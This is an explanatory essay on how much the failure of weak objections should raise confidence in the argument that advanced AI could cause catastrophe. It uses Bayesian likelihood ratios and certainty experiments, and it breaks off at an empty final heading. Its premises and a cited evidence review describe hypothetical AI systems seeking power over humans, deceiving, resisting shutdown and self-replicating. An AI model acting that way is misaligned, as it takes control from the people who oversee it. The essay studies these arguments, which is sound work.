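# How much defeating weak objections supports the case for AI risk

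## The AI risk argument and the objections it usually meets

Some AI researchers and philosophers think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to control the systems they build. Their case, the AI risk argument, reasons mostly from the premises that future AI systems will be highly capable and will pursue goals, that some of those goals will conflict with what people want, and that people will not manage to stop the systems in time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international group of experts, notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe.

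Many of the objections are poor. Some of them, the stock objections, are short and so familiar that proponents' replies have become routine. Someone who watches one objection after another fail may well become more confident that the argument is right. Whether they should, and by how much, is a question about evidence, separate from whether AI is dangerous.

In *The failure of counter-arguments argument*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong defends treating failed objections as evidence for an argument. He reasons that a reader who finds an argument convincing may have missed a subtle flaw, whereas hostile experts know the subject and have a motive to find the weak points, so if their criticisms keep failing, that is evidence for the argument, though not logical proof. Armstrong attributed 30% of the strength of the AI risk argument to the argument itself and 70% to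 the failure of counterarguments. He also remarked that answering critics had become "a kind of paint-by-numbers process". Replying may be that easy because the argument is strong or because the objections are bad.

One commenter on the post complained that Armstrong never said what "the AI risk argument" was. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the same complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wanted to answer their critics but found "no standard argument to respond to". Without stated premises, nobody can tell which objections apply to the argument.

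### The argument in five premises

Published versions of the argument vary in their number of premises. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) has two, while *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), has six. The five premises below closely follow Carlsmith's, with his last two combined.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, business strategy and persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will have an accurate model of what power would make possible.
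2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems whose objectives never lead them to seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do have this fault but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power over humans in unintended and very damaging ways.
5. People will fail to contain this, and it will grow until humanity has permanently lost control of its future or has died out.

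The conclusion is that advanced AI carries a serious chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control.

Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals may all have reason to seek money, computing power and continued operation, because these are useful for almost any goal.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying their probabilities gives the probability that all of them are true. Five premises at 80% each give about 33%, and five at 50% each give about 3%. Carlsmith first estimated the probability of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later. An objection needs to weaken only one premise, since halving the probability of any premise halves the product. But showing that a premise *might* be false achieves very little, because proponents claim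 only a serious chance of catastrophe.

Critics have challenged most of these points. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sorts them by the premise they deny. Some doubt that anyone can build such powerful systems soon (Premise 1). Others ask which kind of disempowerment would happen, or deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe (both Premise 5). Thorstad himself disputes the support for Premises 3 and 4.

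### Kinds of poor objection

A *weak rebuttal* addresses the argument but would be unlikely to expose a flaw if there were one. An example, aimed at Premise 5, is "AI has no body, so it cannot hurt anyone." People who say this have usually not examined how a system might act through computer networks, money or hired people, so they could not tell if none of these would work. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes the objection in a long catalogue, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still gives it its own heading.

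A *misdirected rebuttal* attacks a claim that the argument does not make or need. The usual example is "AI will never be conscious." *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists as a common misconception the belief that a misaligned system (one with goals its makers did not intend) would have to be conscious to pose a threat. The five premises mention planning and objectives, but these do not require consciousness. A chess program, for example, plans towards checkmate, and no one supposes that it feels ambition.

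A rebuttal can be thoughtful, and even correct, without addressing the argument for AI risk. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the popular complaint that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. In their version, it does so by feeding hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate the policy debate, and drawing the attention of companies and politicians towards the future. They find little evidence for most of this. But even if every step were true, all five premises of the AI risk argument could still be true. The complaint is about what people should discuss and spend money on, so defeating it doesn't change the probability of catastrophe.

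A *straw man* is a distorted version of a position, attacked in place of the real one. For example, a critic might doubt that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale, and a proponent might reply that it is naive to think AI will be harmless. Critics do the same when they describe proponents as afraid of robots that hate people. People can attack a straw man in good faith. Yampolskiy uses the category "Skeptics of Strawman" for people who reject the AI risk argument partly because they have encountered only weaker versions of it.

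A *weak man* is a real but poor version of the opposing view, answered as if it were the best one. For example, a proponent of the AI risk argument might refute someone who wrote that AI is just software, then conclude that the critics have no good objections. This is harder to spot than an ordinary straw man because the quotation is accurate. Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, describes Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin's distinction between a form of the fallacy that misrepresents an opponent's argument and one that misrepresents the state of the whole debate by choosing a weak opponent.

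Answering a weak opponent is not in itself a fallacy. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper in argumentation theory, points out that bad arguments can have many adherents and take up a lot of space in a debate, so clearing them away is useful. The mistake is to then conclude that the whole opposition is not worth hearing. The paper also describes an extreme case, the hollow man, in which the speaker invents a silly view and attributes it to an unnamed "some".

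A *steelman* is the strongest version of an opposing view that one can construct. A proponent of the AI risk argument might rebuild the objection "machines don't want anything" as "systems trained on vast amounts of human writing may never pursue one goal at all costs", and answer that instead. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this practice iron-manning and describes both uses and abuses of it.

### One sentence, two readings

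These labels apply to what a person means by an objection, and the same words can express a poor objection or a good one. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker on an all-powerful malevolent computer: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

Pinker may mean that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a thing. That is a weak rebuttal, since under Premises 2 and 3 a company builds the dangerous system because it is profitable and looks safe. He may instead mean that governments and laboratories could recognise the danger beforehand and agree to stop. If that is right, the chain breaks before any dangerous system exists. Swoboda and colleagues consider this checkpoint more promising than later ones, such as switching the machine off once it misbehaves. They still doubt it, because developers find new abilities hard to predict and no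 leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. These doubts about measurement and politics fall far short of refuting the claim.

"An AI system would have no reason to want power" splits in the same way. It may mean that machines lack human ambition, to which instrumental convergence is a good reply: power is useful whatever the goal. It may also mean something closer to Thorstad's view. Thorstad grants that power would help many agents reach their goals and denies that they would therefore pursue it to the point of catastrophe. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Proponents need the further claim that AI systems would care so little about human disempowerment that they would accept it as the price of power. Repeating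 that power is useful does nothing to establish this. (Thorstad's own evidence has limits too. He reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is thin evidence about how a far more capable system would act.)

So a proponent who has "answered" an objection fifty times may have answered one reading of it fifty times.

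### Argument, premises and conclusion

If an objection fails on the reading its author intended, its failure might be evidence that the argument is valid, that its premises are true, or that its conclusion is true, and it can support one of these without supporting the others.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are. Valid arguments can be easy to construct. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc sets out the two-premise argument of Cappelen and his co-authors. The premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion is that they will destroy humanity. This argument is valid, so all the disagreement is about whether the premises are true.

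Longer, informal versions of the argument can be invalid, usually because a word changes meaning partway through. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suspects that "goal-directed" does this. Businesses want systems that reliably get things done, but the danger comes from systems that consistently take every effective opportunity to advance a goal. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of reflexes that tidies a house dependably and never looks for a new way to do it. If economic pressure produces machines like that, "AI systems will be goal-directed" is true in the sense businesses care about and false in the sense the argument depends on. She adds that such a gap "is not necessarily unfillable". Filling a gap makes the argument valid again but adds no support for its premises.

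The premises of the AI risk argument need evidence of their own. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that would contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This label describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, which have since fallen behind the frontier. Uuk and colleagues also stress that their rating does not disconfirm the theoretical arguments. Better experiments could raise or lower the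 rating, but it could not be changed by another refutation of the objection that "AI has no body".

Finally, the conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. Carlsmith says his is "not the only version" of the worry, and people might also lose control gradually, by handing AI one decision after another. Finding a flaw in the argument therefore does not show that AI is safe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point about Thorstad and another critic, J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that the power-seeking claim lacks support in the form the argument needs.

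Proponents can overreach in the other direction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduces its scenarios of irreversible loss of control as ones identified "without arguments proving their impossibility". The absence of such a proof leaves a scenario possible, but this is a much weaker claim than saying it has a serious chance of happening.

### Prior odds, likelihood ratio and posterior odds

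How far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind is a matter for Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 3 mean one chance in favour for every three against, a probability of 25%. The *prior odds* are the odds before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the two gives the *posterior odds*, the odds after the evidence:

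posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Maria wonders whether her neighbours have gone on holiday. She puts the odds that they are away at 1 to 3, then rings their doorbell, and nobody comes. Nobody would answer if they were away, and they miss the bell one time in five when they are at home. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.2, or 5, so the posterior odds are 5 to 3, and the probability that they are away rises from 25% to 62.5%.

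Now suppose Maria taps on the door with one fingernail instead, and again nobody comes. People at home would miss a tap like that nine times in ten, so the likelihood ratio is only 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1. The probability that nobody is home rises from 25% to 27%.

The rule also means that she can't expect ringing the bell to make her more confident, on average, that the neighbours are away. Before she rings, the chance of silence is 40%: 25% because they may be away, plus 15% because they may be at home and miss the bell. Silence would raise her probability that they are away to 62.5%, and an answer would lower it to zero. Weighted by their chances, these outcomes average exactly 25%, which is where she started. Armstrong appeals to this principle, called "conservation of expected evidence": if success would have lowered the probability, failure has to raise it. He is right about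 this, but the size of the increase depends on how surprising the failure was. With the fingernail, the chance of silence was already 92.5%, so silence would raise the probability only slightly.

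## What a failed objection is worth in probability terms

In *The failure of counter-arguments argument* (2013), Armstrong's examples of persuasive writing include Karl Marx, a creationist and the case for AI risk. We can test Marx's claims against history and the creationist's with the scientific method, but we can't yet test the AI risk argument in either way. Readers without time to become experts should therefore look at how its critics have fared. Armstrong calls the critics' repeated failure "good Bayesian evidence" that the argument is sound. He thinks this is much stronger evidence than anything in the argument itself, because a reader who finds no flaw knows only that one person has failed to find one.

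This reasoning is behind Armstrong's split of 30% for the argument and 70% for the failure of counterarguments. He would have put the second figure higher, but the most prominent people in AI had not yet seriously tried to refute the argument. His example of a failed criticism was Holden Karnofsky's, which questioned the value of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's focus on reducing AI risk. Armstrong called the critique cogent but thought old answers with a new emphasis were enough to deal with it.

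One commenter pointed out to Armstrong that a computer could generate millions of incoherent critiques of creationism, and their failure would not make creationism any more credible. The commenter thought the strength of the evidence depends on how much cogent, non-redundant thought the failed critiques contain, so if a hundred experts make the same flawed objection, the first few supply nearly all the evidence. Armstrong disagreed, because a hundred experts repeating one flawed objection would suggest that they had no better one. The commenter replied that the experts might all notice the same obvious point and see no need to look further, leaving any deeper problem unexamined.

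Another commenter argued that if the experts' failure to refute an argument supports it, then the argument's failure to convince the experts counts against it. Armstrong accepted this but called it a small worry. He suspected that the experts were not thinking rationally about AI risk, and he could name only one person, the economist Robin Hanson, who had seriously engaged with the arguments and still rejected them. The thread also included the qualification that an unconvinced expert is strong evidence against an argument only if a good argument would probably have convinced that expert, and nobody expects one to convince an expert creationist.

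### The likelihood ratio of a failed objection

Bayes' rule can settle some of these disputes. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and flawed otherwise. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that a given critic would expose a flaw in the argument if it had one. Let *f* be the probability that the same critic would seem to refute the argument even if it were sound, perhaps through a mistake that nobody notices.

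An objection to a sound argument fails with probability 1 − f. An objection to a flawed argument fails with probability 1 − d. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a failed objection:

likelihood ratio = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

Suppose for simplicity that nobody ever seems to refute a sound argument, so f = 0, and that the reader starts with even odds. If a critic who would find a flaw in an unsound argument 2% of the time fails to find one, the ratio is 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.5%. If the critic would find a flaw half the time, the ratio is 2 and the probability rises to 67%.

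d is close to 0 for a misdirected rebuttal. People who say that AI will never be conscious would say so whether or not AI systems were going to seek power, so refuting them barely changes the odds. The computer-generated critiques of creationism have a d of 0, so each one multiplies the odds by 1, and even a million of them leave the odds unchanged.

The ratio is also 1 whenever f is as large as d. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading a book by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky. The book seemed obviously correct to him until he read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating until he read the replies to them, and so on for several more rounds. He concluded that false arguments about ancient history sounded as convincing to him as true ones, so he should ignore that impression and keep his prior.

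The formula applies to the probability that the argument is sound. The probability of the conclusion moves less, because the conclusion could be true for other reasons. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk even if this argument is flawed. When the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 67%, the probability of the conclusion rises from 60% to 73%.

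Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, argue that an inference from a lack of evidence can be strong. Some logicians would reject any inference from "nobody has refuted it" as an argument from ignorance, which logic textbooks list as a fallacy. The usual example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't. Hahn and Oaksford say this argument is weak because we doubt that our tests could detect ghosts and because we thought ghosts improbable to begin with, not because of its form. "This drug is not toxic, because no toxic effects were observed" has the same form, but it is a good argument if the tests were good. Hahn and Oaksford calculate its strength from the test's sensitivity (the chance of a positive result if the drug is toxic), its selectivity (the chance of a negative result if the drug is harmless) and the prior probability that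 the drug is toxic. If the critic is the test and a flaw is the toxic effect, then sensitivity is d, selectivity is 1 − f, and their calculation gives the same answer as the formula above.

So Armstrong's inference is legitimate, and its strength depends mostly on d. Hahn and Oaksford note that for many clinical and psychological tests, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. Similarly, a successful objection from most critics is more informative than a failed one. If a critic has a d of 0.5 and a 1% chance of seeming to refute a sound argument, a failed objection multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 1.98, while a successful one divides them by 50. It would take six independent failures to make up for one success.

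The same method applies to experts who remain unconvinced. Suppose a sound argument would convince a given expert 60% of the time and a flawed one 30% of the time. If the expert stays unconvinced, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, which counts against the argument. Critics rarely change sides when their objections fail, so a failed objection and an unconvinced expert usually occur together. If this expert also had a d of 0.5 and made an objection that failed, the combined ratio would be about 1.14 instead of 2, treating the two observations as independent.

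### One hundred critics

A ratio of 1.02 is tiny, but the AI risk argument has had many critics. If a hundred critics each have a d of 0.02, and their chances of finding a flaw are independent, the chance that they all miss it is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Their joint failure has a likelihood ratio of about 7.5, which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 88%.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that only one flaw in ten is visible to such critics, and that each critic finds a visible flaw with probability 0.2. Each critic's overall d is still 0.02, but they all miss the same nine flaws in ten, so further failed objections soon add almost no evidence.

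| Critics who failed | Ratio if independent | Probability the argument is sound | Ratio with a shared blind spot | Probability the argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 55% | 1.10 | 52% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 88% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 1,000 | about 600 million | almost 100% | 1.11 | 53% |

An example with 1,000 arguments, half of them sound, shows where the ceiling of 1.11 comes from. These critics can see the flaw in only 50 of the 500 flawed arguments. A hundred critics will expose nearly all of those 50, leaving 500 sound arguments and 450 flawed ones. The odds that a surviving argument is sound are then 500 to 450, or 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of 53%. A thousand more critics of the same kind would not change this.

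The bottom row also shows why it is a mistake to treat such critics as independent. If they were, a thousand casual remarks on social media would make the AI risk argument almost certain. But critics share sources, training and habits of thought. One commenter on Armstrong's post suggested a shared blind spot: parts of the argument were then available only in inconvenient formats, and one part required reading half of a very long series of blog posts. Most critics would have had no chance of finding a flaw in those pages, however many critics there were. Armstrong called this a good point.

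The two middle columns of ratios also affect what his 70% implies. He did not say how he measured an argument's strength, but a natural measure is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, because likelihood ratios multiply and their logarithms add. If failed objections with a joint ratio of 7.5 supply 70% of the total strength, the argument itself must have a ratio of about 2.4. If their joint ratio is only 1.11, the same 70% share implies a ratio of about 1.05 for the argument itself. Someone who accepted both the 70% and the shared blind spot would therefore have almost no evidence for the AI risk argument.

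A different theory of evidence leads to a similar conclusion about the hundred critics. In *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2004) argues that a test which finds no error is good evidence that the error is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it if it were present. She calls such a test severe. The hundred independent critics together make a fairly severe test because they would have exposed a flaw 87% of the time, while the hundred with a shared blind spot would have exposed one only 10% of the time.

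Mayo would still object to doing this with likelihood ratios. In *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022), she imagines a drug company whose trial has shown no benefit. The chief executive tells his analysts to keep dividing the data until some group of patients seems to have improved. They will probably find one even if the drug is useless, but the likelihood ratio for the result they report doesn't reflect the search. Mayo (2025) extends the objection to Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. She argues that a Bayes factor can indicate strong evidence for a claim even when researchers have done little to rule out its flaws.

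Proponents can be similarly selective with critics. Suppose ten independent critics examine a flawed argument, and each has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw (d = 0.5). The chance that all ten expose it is less than one in a thousand, so a proponent will almost always have at least one failed objection to show. If the proponent chooses which objection to show, its failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1.001. Answering a weak man is so misleading because a reader who doesn't know about the other nine critics will treat that ratio as 2.

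A Bayesian can reply that the reader has described the evidence wrongly. The reader observed a proponent choosing to present this failed objection, and the likelihood ratio for that observation is correct. This reply works in the example, where we know the number of critics and how the objection was selected, but someone reading a proponent's list of refuted objections usually doesn't know either.

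### The critic's search

The formula includes d, which depends on how able the critic is, how much they know and how hard they looked, and it has no term for the wording of the objection.

Suppose a passer-by and a computer security specialist both object that AI can't hurt anyone because it has no body. The passer-by has thought about the argument for AI risk for a minute and would have noticed a real flaw, if there were one, one time in a hundred, so the failure of the objection has a likelihood ratio of 1.01 in favor of the argument. The specialist has spent a month trying to break the argument and would have found a real flaw half the time, so the ratio is 2. The objection is equally weak in both cases, but the specialist's failure to find a better one after a month of searching is much stronger evidence for the argument.

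A referee who writes only that a job applicant is punctual and polite hurts the applicant's chances, because a referee who knew of anything better would have mentioned it. Hahn and her co-authors call this being "damned by faint praise" and model it in Bayesian terms. In their model, mildly positive information can lower belief when the listener expects the speaker to have given stronger information if there was any. For the same reason, a weak objection from a well-informed opponent can raise confidence in an argument.

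An experiment in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) suggests that people consider a source's reliability when judging evidence. At Cardiff University, 73 students and staff read short dialogues on topics such as privatising public transport, in which the evidence came from sources such as a non-governmental research body or passers-by interviewed in the street. They rated how convinced the listener should be, from 0 to 10. The average was 5.58 for the more reliable sources and 3.21 for the less reliable ones, a much bigger gap than the one between positive and negative arguments (4.53 and 4.27). The experiment measured what people find convincing, and its sources were making claims, not searching for flaws. It does show that ordinary readers can take account of a source when they know what it is, but they don't know this when a proponent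 writes only that "critics say" something.

Critics don't usually say how hard they looked for a flaw, but a poor objection suggests that they did not look very hard. Suppose half of all expert critics have studied the argument properly and would find a flaw, if one exists, 50% of the time. The other half have only glanced at it and would find one 2% of the time. Among critics who find no flaw, 90% of those who glanced at the argument produce a poor objection, compared with 30% of those who studied it, and the rest produce a thoughtful one. A poor objection that fails then has a likelihood ratio of 1.16 in favor of the argument being sound, while a thoughtful objection that fails has a ratio of 1.79. The thoughtful objection is stronger evidence because it probably came from someone who studied the argument and was more likely to notice a real flaw. A record made up largely of poor objections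 therefore gives proponents less support than an equally long record of thoughtful objections that failed, even if experts made all of them.

The dispute about the hundred experts depends on the same point. Suppose each expert has a 50% chance of finding a deeper flaw if they keep looking. If they all kept looking and still gave the same flawed objection, Armstrong is right that they probably have nothing better. But if only one expert in twenty looks further after thinking of the obvious objection, each expert's d falls from 0.5 to 0.025, and the commenter is right. We can't tell which happened just from knowing that they all gave the same objection.

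Effort doesn't guarantee a high d either. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted scientists to sincerely try to refute their theories. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), Mayo comments that "sincerely trying" to find flaws is not enough, and that the requirement has to be objective. An economist could spend a year sincerely trying to refute the AI risk argument and still have little chance of noticing a mistake about how engineers train AI systems.

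### Would a reader have heard of a successful objection?

A critic might also find a flaw that the reader never hears about. In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines the everyday inference stated in the title. Another paper, *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, sets out his conditions for gaining knowledge by this inference. There must be a source that tends to report on such matters, reliably uncovers and publishes them, and has had enough time to do so. The reader must have come across no such report, and would have come across one if it existed.

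The paper gives one case where these conditions hold and one where they don't. A woman in Manhattan overhears a co-worker say that Canada has declared war on the United States. She rightly disbelieves it, because the newspapers would have reported a war. A white industrial worker in Detroit in the 1980s overhears that the police keep stopping Black drivers in one neighbourhood for no legitimate reason. He disbelieves it for the same reason, but his newspaper does not reliably cover such stops, and the story is true. Neither person can tell from the lack of coverage alone whether this reasoning is reliable.

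Applied to the AI risk argument, the inference is that if it had a fatal flaw, someone would have pointed it out by now. Surveys of actual critics would have to show whether enough people with the right knowledge have looked, and some flaws in mathematics and computer security have taken a long time to surface. The inference also requires that people come across reports of any flaw that is found. This is a problem for proponents in particular, because someone who reads mostly other proponents will see the objections that proponents like to answer. A commenter asked Armstrong whether he was assuming that effective criticisms would be published where people could expect to find them. He said yes, and called the assumption reasonable. The commenter pointed out that it fails if someone controls the discussion and lets in only bad criticisms. The same filtering can happen unintentionally, since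 easy objections are more enjoyable to refute and to pass on.

Goldberg describes a comparable mistake in an article for the Illinois Times. A friend of his denied that global extreme poverty had fallen over two decades, saying he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but news outlets had given it little coverage. Goldberg warns that such expectations can make people very confident about things they have badly wrong.

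Silence can also be partly informative. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a staff picnic. Someone asks whether Smith is coming, and the organiser says that Smith hasn't said he's not coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, we learn nothing from this. If everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In between, confidence should rise with the number of replies. Confidence in the AI risk argument should likewise rise with the share of people capable of finding a flaw who have looked for one and reported back. A large number of failed objections does not reveal that share, because the objections may have come from people who were not capable of finding a flaw.

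The probabilities of these requirements multiply. Suppose the argument is flawed and each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones do: an able person looks for the flaw, finds it, publishes it, reaches the reader, and is understood. The reader then has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of ending up with a successful objection. Not having met one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 60%. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the premises of the AI risk argument in the same way, and in both cases the product can be low even when each step is likely.

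### Who decides that an objection has failed

These calculations assume that whoever judges an objection can tell when it succeeds. Proponents judging objections to their own argument may not be able to. Suppose they wrongly dismiss 60% of successful objections. If the argument is flawed, a critic with a d of 0.5 exposes the flaw half the time, but proponents acknowledge it in only 40% of those cases, or 20% overall. They therefore judge the objection a failure with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.8, or 1.25, instead of 2, and the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to only 56%.

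With a judge like this, even a critic who is certain to find the flaw gives a ratio of at most 1.67. Extra critics may not help much, because people who have dismissed an objection once will probably dismiss it again when someone else raises it. If all the critics find the same flaw and the proponents judge it only once, the ratio stays at 1.67 however many critics there are.

In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter raised the extreme case by asking what the advice would mean for a creationist whom nothing could convince. This person has seen every counterargument fail but would have judged them failures regardless, so the ratio is 1. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem. He said that the critics of AI risk had committed no logical fallacies that would settle the matter objectively, and that his view that they had failed was "a judgement call on my part". Someone in the thread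 suggested seeing how well the argument convinces people who do not yet believe it. Someone rejected this because unusual arguments rarely convince people, whatever their merits, and said it might work better to take such a person through the argument, a rebuttal, the answer to the rebuttal and so on, and then ask whether the rebuttals worked.

Proponents can wrongly dismiss objections without being dishonest. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, discusses an experiment in which people with opposite views on capital punishment read the same studies, some suggesting that it deters murder and others that it doesn't. Each side tended to become more confident of what it already believed. Participants examined the unwelcome studies more closely than the welcome ones, and many of the faults they found were real.

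Kelly uses Cebes, a character from Plato, to separate two ways of resisting an argument. Cebes is sure that humans do not have immortal souls, and Socrates offers him an argument that they do. In the first case, Cebes concludes that the argument must contain a mistake because its conclusion is false, and he doesn't look for the mistake. Kelly considers this generally illegitimate. In the second, Cebes has the same suspicion but examines the argument so thoroughly because of it that he finds a subtle shift in the meaning of a word. Kelly thinks this is perfectly legitimate, because the flaw is real and Cebes can point to it.

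A proponent who finds real mistakes in fifty objections is like the second Cebes. All fifty replies may be correct, but the proponent has not examined the replies themselves, the premises of the AI risk argument, or the record of easy wins as thoroughly as the objections. Kelly stresses that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternative explanations a person is aware of, and people search harder for alternatives when the evidence is unwelcome. For a proponent, the repeated failure of critics is very welcome evidence, and the obvious explanation is that the argument is sound. The critics may also have failed because they were poorly informed or stopped too early, but a proponent has little reason to look for those explanations.

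Unequal scrutiny affects critics too. People who dislike the AI risk argument will search it harder for flaws, which raises d. Armstrong relied on this when he counted critics' hostility in favour of his method. But critics will also be easily satisfied with their own objections, so they are more likely to stop at the first one that seems to work, as the commenter on the hundred experts suspected.

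Kelly thinks that people who reason in this way can be reasonable. He compares it to hearing about a man called Leopold from one acquaintance, who passes on everything bad about him and suppresses everything good. A listener who doesn't know this can reasonably think badly of Leopold, but must reconsider after finding out. Similarly, people who know about unequal scrutiny should become less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. Kelly doesn't say how much less confident. For a proponent of the AI risk argument, the adjustment means allowing that some of the objections counted as failures may have succeeded.

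## Experiments on people who fend off weak attacks

Proponents can use probability theory to work out how much confidence they should gain when an objection fails. Psychologists have measured how much confidence people do gain when they fend off an attack on their opinions, and how hard they are to persuade afterwards. One effect can occur without the other. A proponent who has refuted a hundred stock objections might be too sure of the AI risk argument, or might be no surer than before but harder for the next critic to persuade. None of the experiments below recruited AI risk proponents. Most asked students about matters such as university exams and toothbrushing, so applying the results to a dispute about AI is an extrapolation.

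### Certainty after resisting a message

*Attitude certainty* is how sure a person is of an opinion, and psychologists measure it separately from the opinion itself. Two people can oppose a new tax equally strongly while only one is sure about it. *Resisting Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* (Tormala and Petty, 2004) describes a telephone survey in which the psychologist John Bassili asked people for their views on three issues and then presented them with a counterargument. The more certain people were, the less they changed their minds.

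In experiments published in 2002, Tormala and Petty tested whether resisting persuasion also makes people more certain. Undergraduates read a proposal to make passing a comprehensive exam a graduation requirement at their university, an idea students tend to dislike. The proposal claimed that the exams would raise grades and starting salaries, among other benefits. The students listed counterarguments, then rated the exam policy and said how certain they were of their rating.

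Two groups read the same text. The researchers told one group that it contained the strongest arguments the university could come up with. They told the other that its arguments were weak and had been included to get reactions to all kinds of points. A control group learned about the policy but read an unrelated article.

Average opinion of the exams was about the same in all three groups, so the proposal persuaded neither the students who thought they had resisted strong arguments nor those who thought the arguments were weak. But the groups differed in certainty, which averaged 6.16 in the "strong" group, 5.10 in the control group and 4.33 in the "weak" group. In a second experiment the averages were 5.39, 4.83 and 4.78. In both experiments the "strong" group was significantly more certain than the control group, while the "weak" group did not differ significantly from it.

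The groups' counterarguments were equal in number and quality, so the "strong" group had not defended itself any better. Tormala and Petty think the students noticed that they had resisted and asked themselves why. If a strong attack has failed, the likely explanation is that the opinion is correct. A weak attack would have failed against a mistaken opinion too, so the person learns very little from resisting it.

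This reasoning matches the likelihood ratio of a failed objection, and the students got its direction right without any mathematics. If proponents of the AI risk argument reason the same way, refuting "AI has no body" will hardly affect their certainty, as long as they recognise the objection as weak.

However, the students relied on a label, and the text was the same whichever label it had. Suppose a proponent fills a page titled "the best arguments against AI risk" with stock objections. Readers who trust the title, like the "strong" group, will draw a reasonable conclusion from false information and become more certain than the objections justify. Answering a weak man can have the same effect.

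The label also affected how closely students' opinion of the exams matched how they intended to vote on them. The correlation was 0.89 in the "strong" group, 0.72 in the "weak" group and 0.68 in the control group. In another experiment, students spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated task and then read a second message in favour of the exams, with new arguments. Only those who believed they had already resisted a strong message resisted this one, while the "weak" group was persuaded as much as the control group.

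### Eminent critics and attentive readers

People also judge an attack by who makes it. In two further experiments, published in 2004, Tormala and Petty varied the expertise of the source. Participants who argued against a message from a highly expert source became more certain of their original opinion, but resisting a message from a source with little expertise had no effect on certainty. The effect did not depend on telling participants to look for counterarguments.

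The expertise effect appeared only when people thought carefully about the message, which psychologists call high elaboration. In two other studies, Tormala and Petty compared people by how much they reported thinking about the message and by how much they generally enjoy thinking. Resisting persuasion raised certainty mainly among those who thought more. Someone who scrolls past a refuted objection on social media will probably gain little certainty from it, while the people who write the refutations are most open to the effect.

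Suppose a famous machine learning researcher tells an interviewer that AI can't hurt anyone because it has no body. The weakness of the objection should leave a proponent's certainty unchanged, but the researcher's expertise should raise it. The experiments varied the label and the source separately, so they don't show which has the larger effect. The proponent would probably gain more certainty from hearing the objection from the researcher than from a stranger.

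Some increase in the proponent's confidence would be justified, since even a poor objection from an expert is slight evidence that there is no flaw to find. But the proponent will become too confident if they respond to the expert's reputation without asking how long the expert looked for a flaw.

### Refuting an objection or restating the case

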